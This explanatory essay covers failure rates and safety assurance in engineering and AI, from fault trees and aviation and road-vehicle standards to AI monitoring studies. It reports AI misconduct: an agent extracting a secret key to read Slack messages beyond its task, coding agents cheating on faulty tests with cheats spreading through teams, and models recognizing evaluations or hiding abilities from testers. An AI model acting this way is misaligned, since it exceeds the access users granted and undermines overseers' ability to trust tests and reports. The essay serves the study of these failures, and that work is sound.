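OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method, in which GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor graded the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received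 73, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

False flags could make the improvement look smaller than it is. If 20 of each model's flags were false, the real counts would be 14 and 53, a reduction of 74% instead of 53%. Apart from synthetic tests of the monitor, every flag so far at level 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, has been false.

Recognizing the test could have the opposite effect. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. The awareness Astra expressed in its reasoning therefore does not explain why it had fewer flags, although awareness it did not express could.

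The replay also covers only the agent's final turn, starting from work that earlier models had done, so it might miss a failure that develops over hours of the new model's own decisions. OpenAI recommends evaluations that match the length of real runs in its account of safeguards for long-running models.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Independent researchers cannot access OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors agreed to share their chats in return for free use of ChatGPT models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, and 95% of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues found that the average error was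 a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure must occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The data are old, and most of the conversations are short. In the six categories most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

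Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favor OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. The ranking nearly matched one from Petri for the 11 models that appeared in both. Petri is an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common failures. A sample of 10,000 prompts is too small to reveal much about rare ones.

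## Lowering the failure rate with redundancy and independent checks

Engineers usually achieve failure rates as low as once in a billion hours by combining parts that fail much more often, arranged so that one failure does not cause an accident. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent. The failures of real safeguards are usually correlated, and the correlation can matter more than the number of safeguards.

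### Fail-safe design

Fail-safe design limits the harm a failure can do, however often it happens. Under a US rule for airliner brakes, for example, no single failure may more than double the stopping distance. The FAA considers that limit safe enough without an analysis of how the failure might occur.

Another common design compares two channels, each a set of equipment or software that can do the job by itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the surfaces that give the wing extra lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures to land. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red whenever two programs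 gave different results.

This design needs a safe state to fall back on, such as a train waiting at a red signal. An airliner cannot stop in midair, and a whole fleet of driverless taxis stopping in traffic at once can cause harm. Comparing the two programs' outputs also misses any failure in which both give the same wrong answer.

### Fault trees

Engineers can look for weak points in a design by drawing a fault tree. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman I missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. The analyst starts with the accident to avoid, the "top event", and works down through the failures that could cause it. Under an OR gate, any one of the failures is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. If two failures are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

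AND gate: p₁ × p₂

OR gate: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is nearly p₁ + p₂ when both are small

Suppose an emergency shutdown system has two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands, and either channel can close a single fuel valve. The valve sticks once in 100,000 demands. The system fails if the valve sticks OR if channel A fails AND channel B fails:

0.00001 + (0.0001 × 0.0001) = 0.00001001

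The valve is a single point of failure and causes 99.9% of these failures, so improving the channels would barely reduce the failure rate. A second, independent valve on the same pipe would cut the system's failure rate about 1,000-fold, to roughly one in 100 million.

### Failures with a shared cause

That last figure is far too optimistic if something can disable both channels at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A flood, a power cut or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors could similarly disable both channels of the shutdown system.

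Suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. The probability that both fail on the same demand is then

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² = 0.000005009

or about five in a million, 500 times as high as if the failures were independent. Engineers call the 5% the beta factor. The table shows how it affects other arrangements, assuming that a shared cause disables every channel.

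| Arrangement | Failures per million demands, if independent | With 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100 | 100 |
| Two channels, either can act | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| Three channels, any one can act | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03 | 5.03 |

A third channel barely reduces the failure rate once shared causes dominate. Its main benefit is fewer false shutdowns. If either of two channels can shut down a plant, a single false alarm is enough to do it. Requiring two of three channels to agree prevents most of these shutdowns.

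Making each channel more reliable also helps less than it seems to. If each channel failed a tenth as often, independent double failures would become 100 times rarer, but shared failures would become only ten times rarer. Shared causes would produce no more double failures than independent failures do only if they accounted for at most about one in 10,000 of each channel's failures.

Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses failure reports from US nuclear plants to estimate how often equipment failures share a cause. A new kind of system has no such failure history. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, accept that separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding can make physical failures in redundant channels nearly independent. None of these measures helps if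 the channels run the same faulty program.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

A neural network that drives a car is too complicated to verify, but engineers can add a much simpler monitor that can override it. The monitor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. Its program could be short enough for engineers to prove that it follows this rule.

The benefit does not depend on the controller and the monitor failing independently. Suppose the controller chooses a dangerous move once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor has no faults. At worst, a faulty monitor would miss every dangerous move. The chance that a dangerous move gets through is therefore at most

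0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This assumes that the controller fails equally often whether or not the monitor has a fault. The one-in-a-million result is an average over the engineers' uncertainty. There is a 99% chance that no dangerous moves get through, and a 1% chance that up to one in 10,000 demands ends in a dangerous move.

The monitor also can't stop dangerous moves that its rules don't cover. If the rules cover only 90% of dangerous moves, even a monitor that applies them perfectly lets through one per 100,000 demands, ten times the figure above. A monitor that uses the same camera as the controller may miss the same obstacle. Stricter rules would catch more dangerous moves but also interrupt more safe ones, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

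Developers of AI assistants often use a second language model to screen the first one's answers. The screening model is too complex to verify, so developers need evidence that the two models don't miss the same things.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

N-version programming is an attempt to make software redundant. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently by having 27 students at two universities write missile defense software that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

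Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran the same million tests. The average program failed 0.07% of the million, and six programs never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed the same test on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities.

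Programs can fail together even if their faults are different, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs independently fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million that would result if their failures were independent across all inputs.

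Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's methods. They argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small. In their own experiment, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

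In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The strongest answer to the criticism is a NASA-led experiment that also rejected independence, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own.

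Voting can still greatly reduce failures when they are not independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs failed an average of about 40 times in a million tests, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about one.

### Repeating the experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same problem to AI agents. They collected 69 attempts across five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more.

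| Result over a million tests | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | About 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

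The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, but voting helped them much less, cutting failures threefold compared with about 17-fold for the students. Even the threefold figure may overstate the benefit, because one bad program caused 56% of the agents' failures. Discarding that program would have reduced the average from 387 failures per program to 173 without any voting.

Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the agent did not reliably help. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests.

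### Why experiments cannot establish independence

When a system fails often, its failures can reveal that its programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment can establish independence for a system that almost never fails. Suppose three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, a vote between them fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of the vote failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

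Testing would not settle which figure is right. In another example, each program fails once per 100,000 hours, and programs fail together once per 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance of producing a joint failure. Engineers who took the absence of joint failures as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

A more realistic model could include a term for joint failures, but measuring that term would run into the same limits on testing time. Redundancy might still make a system extremely reliable, but Butler and Finelli argue that engineers could not confirm this by experiment.

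### Different language models make the same errors

Developers often ask several language models the same question, or use one company's model to check another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

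More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models that gave the same right answer would all be marked wrong. But shared errors still make automated grading less reliable. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given, so a failure rate measured this way would be too low.

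Shared errors can also make a majority vote worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting does not reveal which one. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would have a correct majority on 98% of questions.

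When models estimate a number and the developer averages their answers, a formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent models that would be equally useful. If the errors of N models all have a correlation of ρ with one another, it is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, averaging 15 models is as effective as averaging 2.9 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above 3.3. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the models share.

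### Voting on every step of a long task

Voting can work very well when errors are close to random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. A model that made one error per 1,000 moves would have almost no chance of finishing.

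The researchers made a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

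1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task without an error.

| Error rate of a single answer | k = 1 (no voting) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

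Even with one error in 10 answers, k = 8 would give a 98% chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

The total number of answers needed grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, s. Each step needs about k/(2p − 1) answers, and the required k grows with the logarithm of s, so the total is proportional to s × ln s. At one error per 1,000 answers, raising k from 3 to 4 allows a task about 1,000 times as long with the same chance of success. The longer task would need about 1,330 times as many answers, since it has 1,000 times as many steps and each step needs a third more.

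Voting on longer pieces of work is much less efficient, because answers match only if every step is the same. With a 1% error rate, asking for 500 moves at a time would make the whole task over 100 times as expensive.

The method depends on the right answer being the most common one at every step. If a model gives the right answer to one step only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting with k = 3 gets that step right 23% of the time. Raising k lowers this further, to 2% at k = 10. A single step like that among a million would probably ruin the task.

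Some steps in the puzzle had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into steps. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched. An agent that is fixing a large program or negotiating a contract has to decide what the steps are, and two good answers may look completely different. If all the votes are based on the same misunderstanding of the task, they will agree on the wrong action.

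### Failures that spread between agents

The votes in the puzzle came from separate calls that could not see one another. But many teams of agents share their work, so one agent's failure can cause other agents to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

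When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. If three agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, a majority would cheat 1.4% of the time. If each had a 94% chance, a majority would cheat 99% of the time, so a majority vote would almost always approve the cheat.

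Some agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

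The results may not apply equally to every model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in real use.

A test of single agents could therefore badly underestimate how often a team fails. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. When agents are supposed to check one another, developers can also hide each agent's answer until all have submitted. This prevents copying, but agents built on the same model may still make the same mistake.

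## Building the case for approval

Regulators have to decide whether an airliner may carry passengers long before anyone could measure a failure rate of one per billion hours. Redundancy does not solve this problem, because nobody can measure in advance how often the redundant parts will fail together. Regulators rely instead on evidence about how the developer looked for hazards and checked its work, and on an argument that this evidence shows the system is safe enough.

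The FAA does not use probabilities to assess some equipment. For example, it could not define scenarios for analyzing the risk from a faulty escape slide because so many different events can lead to an evacuation. Instead, it requires particular design features or specific reliability tests. Aviation treats software similarly.

### From hazards to assurance levels

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the airplane has to do, such as slow down after landing, and work out how each function could fail, whether by stopping, working incorrectly, or starting when it shouldn't. They repeat this for each system and assign every failure condition to a severity class, from minor to catastrophic.

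One device can have failure conditions in very different classes. A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forward to slow the airplane on the runway. If it fails to deploy on a long, dry runway, the crew can use the brakes, but if it deploys in flight, the airplane may crash, as a Lauda Air Boeing 767 did in 1991. Software that keeps the reverser closed in flight therefore needs the strictest treatment, even though most landings would be safe without a reverser.

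Engineers then use fault trees to divide the safety requirement among the parts. A hydraulic valve, for example, gets a maximum failure rate. Software gets a level from A to E based on the worst failure condition it could cause. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets the objectives for each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
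|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Most of the objectives concern how requirements are turned into code. Developers break each broad requirement into detailed ones, write code to meet them, and keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests. The links run in both directions, so reviewers can also find code that has no requirement and may do something nobody intended.

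Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a thrust reverser may deploy only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the wheels are either spinning or bearing weight. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show the effect of each condition.

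| Test | Lever pulled | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Reverser deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels' spin, and tests 3 and 4 only in the weight. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

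### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate from records of similar valves wearing out. A new program has no such record. Its failures come from design mistakes, and testing is too short to show that they cause less than one failure in a billion hours. Using a made-up failure rate in a fault tree would also be dangerous. If engineers assumed that two programs each failed once in 10 million hours and multiplied the rates, they would get one failure in 100 trillion hours, with no evidence for that figure.

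Aviation's rules give much less credit for redundancy. Under ARP4754B, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, two sufficiently independent functions can each be developed at level B, one level below A, when only their joint failure would be catastrophic. Even this small reduction in rigor depends on the independence that Knight and Leveson's experiment called into question.

The main objection to assurance levels is that following a process does not establish a failure rate. Level A has two more objectives than level B, plus 12 more independent checks, yet the tolerable rate for a catastrophic condition is 100 times lower than for a hazardous one. Nobody has shown that the extra work makes software fail 100 times less often. An assessor can say at most that careful work raises the probability that the program has no dangerous faults.

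Aviation's reply is its service record. Daniels and Tudor cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service was lost because software failed to implement its requirements. If airliners flew a billion hours in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 such losses per billion hours for all the software on an airplane combined. Dividing that bound equally among 100 catastrophic failure conditions gives 3 per 100 billion hours for each, well below the limit.

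The service record is good evidence about the average program that aviation has built so far, but it provides little evidence about a program built in a new way. We also can't tell from it how much DO-178C contributed, because the same airliners had conservative designs, backup systems and trained crews. And it leaves out mistakes in the requirements, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter the failure. The US Congress responded with a law in 2020, and in its current guidance the FAA accordingly emphasizes that manufacturers must clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times.

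### What machine learning breaks

Machine learning undermines detailed requirements, traceability and code coverage, the three things that DO-178C's objectives depend on most.

A developer can require a neural network to find the runway in a camera image, but can't break that requirement down into rules about pixels. The training images take the place of the detailed requirements. If they include no snow-covered runways, a requirement is missing, and no reviewer will find the gap by reading the code. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), acknowledges that breaking requirements down in the usual way may not fully describe such a system, and that the system's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

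Traceability fails because no individual weight in the network implements a particular requirement. Reviewers therefore can't look for unintended functions by searching for weights that match no requirement.

Full code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and indicates almost nothing about how many of the network's behaviors the tests have exercised. A typical network runs the same few lines of multiplication and addition many times with different numbers, so a single image may exercise every line and every decision in the code. But a network with 1,000 units that can each be on or off has up to 2^1000 combinations of unit states, a number with 302 digits.

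EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", which adds evidence about data and training to the usual evidence about code. Applicants have to define the system's operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and show that the network works on new data and tolerates small disturbances. EASA had Airbus Protect and two partners spend two years researching practical ways to demonstrate this.

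The arithmetic of failure-free tests also applies to testing on new data. Suppose a network looks for the runway once a second, and one wrong answer could cause a hazardous failure. To stay within one failure per 10 million hours, it can be wrong at most once in 36 billion images, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 108 billion independent images without an error. If the failure would be only minor, with a limit of one per 1,000 hours, 11 million images would be enough. Test data alone could therefore be enough to approve a network whose failures would be minor, but one whose failures could be hazardous would need something more, such as a conventional monitor that can override it.

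### The unfinished aviation rules

The standard meant to fill this gap is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee for it in 2019. The committee's first publication compared existing aerospace standards with how developers build machine-learning systems.

The standard, which EUROCAE originally planned to publish by the end of 2025, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and the committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a new target of June 2026. In early December 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31 and a meeting scheduled for December 7. Worked examples and a document on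 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

EASA's own rules are also incomplete. EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention in real time. To meet the EU AI Act's requirements, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal as a generic framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

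In June 2026, EASA extended its draft technical guidance to level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until August 12. While the guidance is in draft, a company seeking approval for a machine-learned system can work from it, but has to agree with the regulator case by case on what evidence is needed. EASA encourages such companies to start talking to regulators early.

EASA's position is that an AI tool used to help build aircraft might not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. An AI agent could therefore write flight software under the existing scheme if the checks on its code do not depend on the agent.

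### Three standards for road vehicles

Road vehicles have separate standards for different causes of failure. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian. If a memory error corrupted the camera image, the problem falls under ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. If everything worked as designed but the network did not recognize a person carrying a large mirror, the problem falls under ISO 21448. UL 4600 covers the argument that the whole vehicle is safe, including maintenance and the instructions remote staff give the car.

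ISO 26262 resembles the aviation scheme. Engineers score each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for how often the situation arises, and 1 to 3 for how hard it is to control. A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Suppose a steering fault could kill someone (3) in an everyday situation (4), but most drivers could correct it (2). The total is 9, which puts the fault at level C. In a car without a driver, the control score rises to 3 and the fault moves to level D.

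At level D, dangerous random hardware failures must stay below about one per 100 million hours. For software, the standard prescribes development methods but sets no maximum failure rate.

ISO 21448 covers systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. Developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, but it is hard to decide when to stop searching.

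A statistical result by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can be used to estimate how often further driving will reveal new kinds of hazardous situation. If k kinds each occurred exactly once in a test of n miles, the rate is about k/n per mile. For example, 20 such kinds in 100,000 miles imply a new one about every 5,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 500 million miles a year would at first meet about 270 new kinds a day. The estimate assumes that the cars will keep driving on the same mix of roads, and it does not measure how severe the new situations will be.

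UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It has long lists of hazards and mistakes that developers must consider, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum crash rate, so the developer has to choose and defend both.

### The 2026 UN regulations

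On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two regulations on automated driving, both of which require a safety case. One is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, as in Europe and Japan. The other also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the main requirements. Manufacturers need a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. Auditors check that it covers the whole life of the driving system. Manufacturers must also use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

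Simulators and other test environments have to meet credibility criteria of their own. A manufacturer can support its simulator's credibility by using it to predict the results of track tests before running them.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles continuously and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The regulations therefore don't require all the proof before approval. This is sensible for failure rates that only a large fleet can measure, but the first passengers and other road users bear some of the risk while the manufacturer collects the evidence. Authorities also have to decide for themselves what counts as an unreasonable risk.

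### One branch of a safety case

A safety case for a driverless fleet might contain hundreds of claims. One might be that the cars enter closed freeway lanes at most once per 10 million freeway miles. The developer could support that claim with three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A car meets a construction zone at most once per 1,000 freeway miles | Logs from 5 million freeway miles | Roadwork may increase in summer |
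| A car enters a closed lane in at most 1 in 10,000 zones | 30,000 simulated zones without a failure | The simulated cars may see cones more clearly than real ones do |
| The simulation includes every layout that matters | All 2,000 zones recorded on real roads match a simulated layout | Rarer layouts may be missing |

Multiplying the first two rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, gives one closed-lane entry per 10 million miles, which is exactly the rate in the main claim.

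The third claim is the weakest. Although all 2,000 zones matched, by the rule of three up to about 1 in 670 zones could have a layout missing from the simulation. If the cars failed in every such zone, they would enter a closed lane about once per 670,000 miles, 15 times as often as claimed. The simulated tests would not reveal this even if there were 30 million of them instead of 30,000.

The developer could record about 30,000 real zones, which would lower the possible share of missing layouts to 1 in 10,000. A quicker option is to keep the cars off stretches with reported roadwork. If that avoided 95% of the zones, the worst case would improve 20-fold, to one entry per 13 million miles. But the improvement could be smaller, because unusual layouts are probably most common at emergency repairs, which crews may not have reported yet. The developer should state this doubt in the safety case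 and name an observation that would lead it to take the cars off the freeway, such as a single entry into a closed lane.

Small doubts also add up across a long argument. If a conclusion depends on ten claims and the assessor is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%.

### The case against safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. They had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

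Nancy Leveson, who ran the multi-version programming experiment with John Knight, sees this as a danger in the method itself. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson argues that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases have partly adopted this advice. They now often write objections, known as defeaters, into the argument, and require the developer to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This helps only if someone with a reason to find fault writes the objections. An assessor whom the developer pays and can dismiss has less reason to find fault than a regulator that can refuse approval.

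A safety case also needs evidence that its safeguards are switched on, because a safeguard that does well in tests provides no protection while it is off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for 11 months.

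### An outside review of Anthropic's argument

That disclosure came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also contains one of the most detailed public safety arguments about a frontier AI model. The argument addresses whether Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The *Risk Report* concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low as of July 15. Anthropic had rated that risk very low in February.

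The argument has eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behavior in all contexts. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The remaining claims cover the safeguards against other kinds of misalignment, the completeness of the list of threats, and the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model.

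The tests behind this argument could all fail together, as redundant channels can, because a misaligned model that recognized them as tests could behave well in every one. One limitation Anthropic lists is that a model could know it is being tested without evaluators noticing. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had already raised this problem as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage.

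METR's staff reviewed the new argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

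Jurkovic and colleagues thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters for the next model because the argument that a model can't do much damage weakens with every gain in ability, and Anthropic itself warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. An argument from good safeguards could still apply to a more capable model, but the reviewers found that part inadequate. The argument from limited ability also assumes that the models were not hiding what they could do.

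Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond what people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

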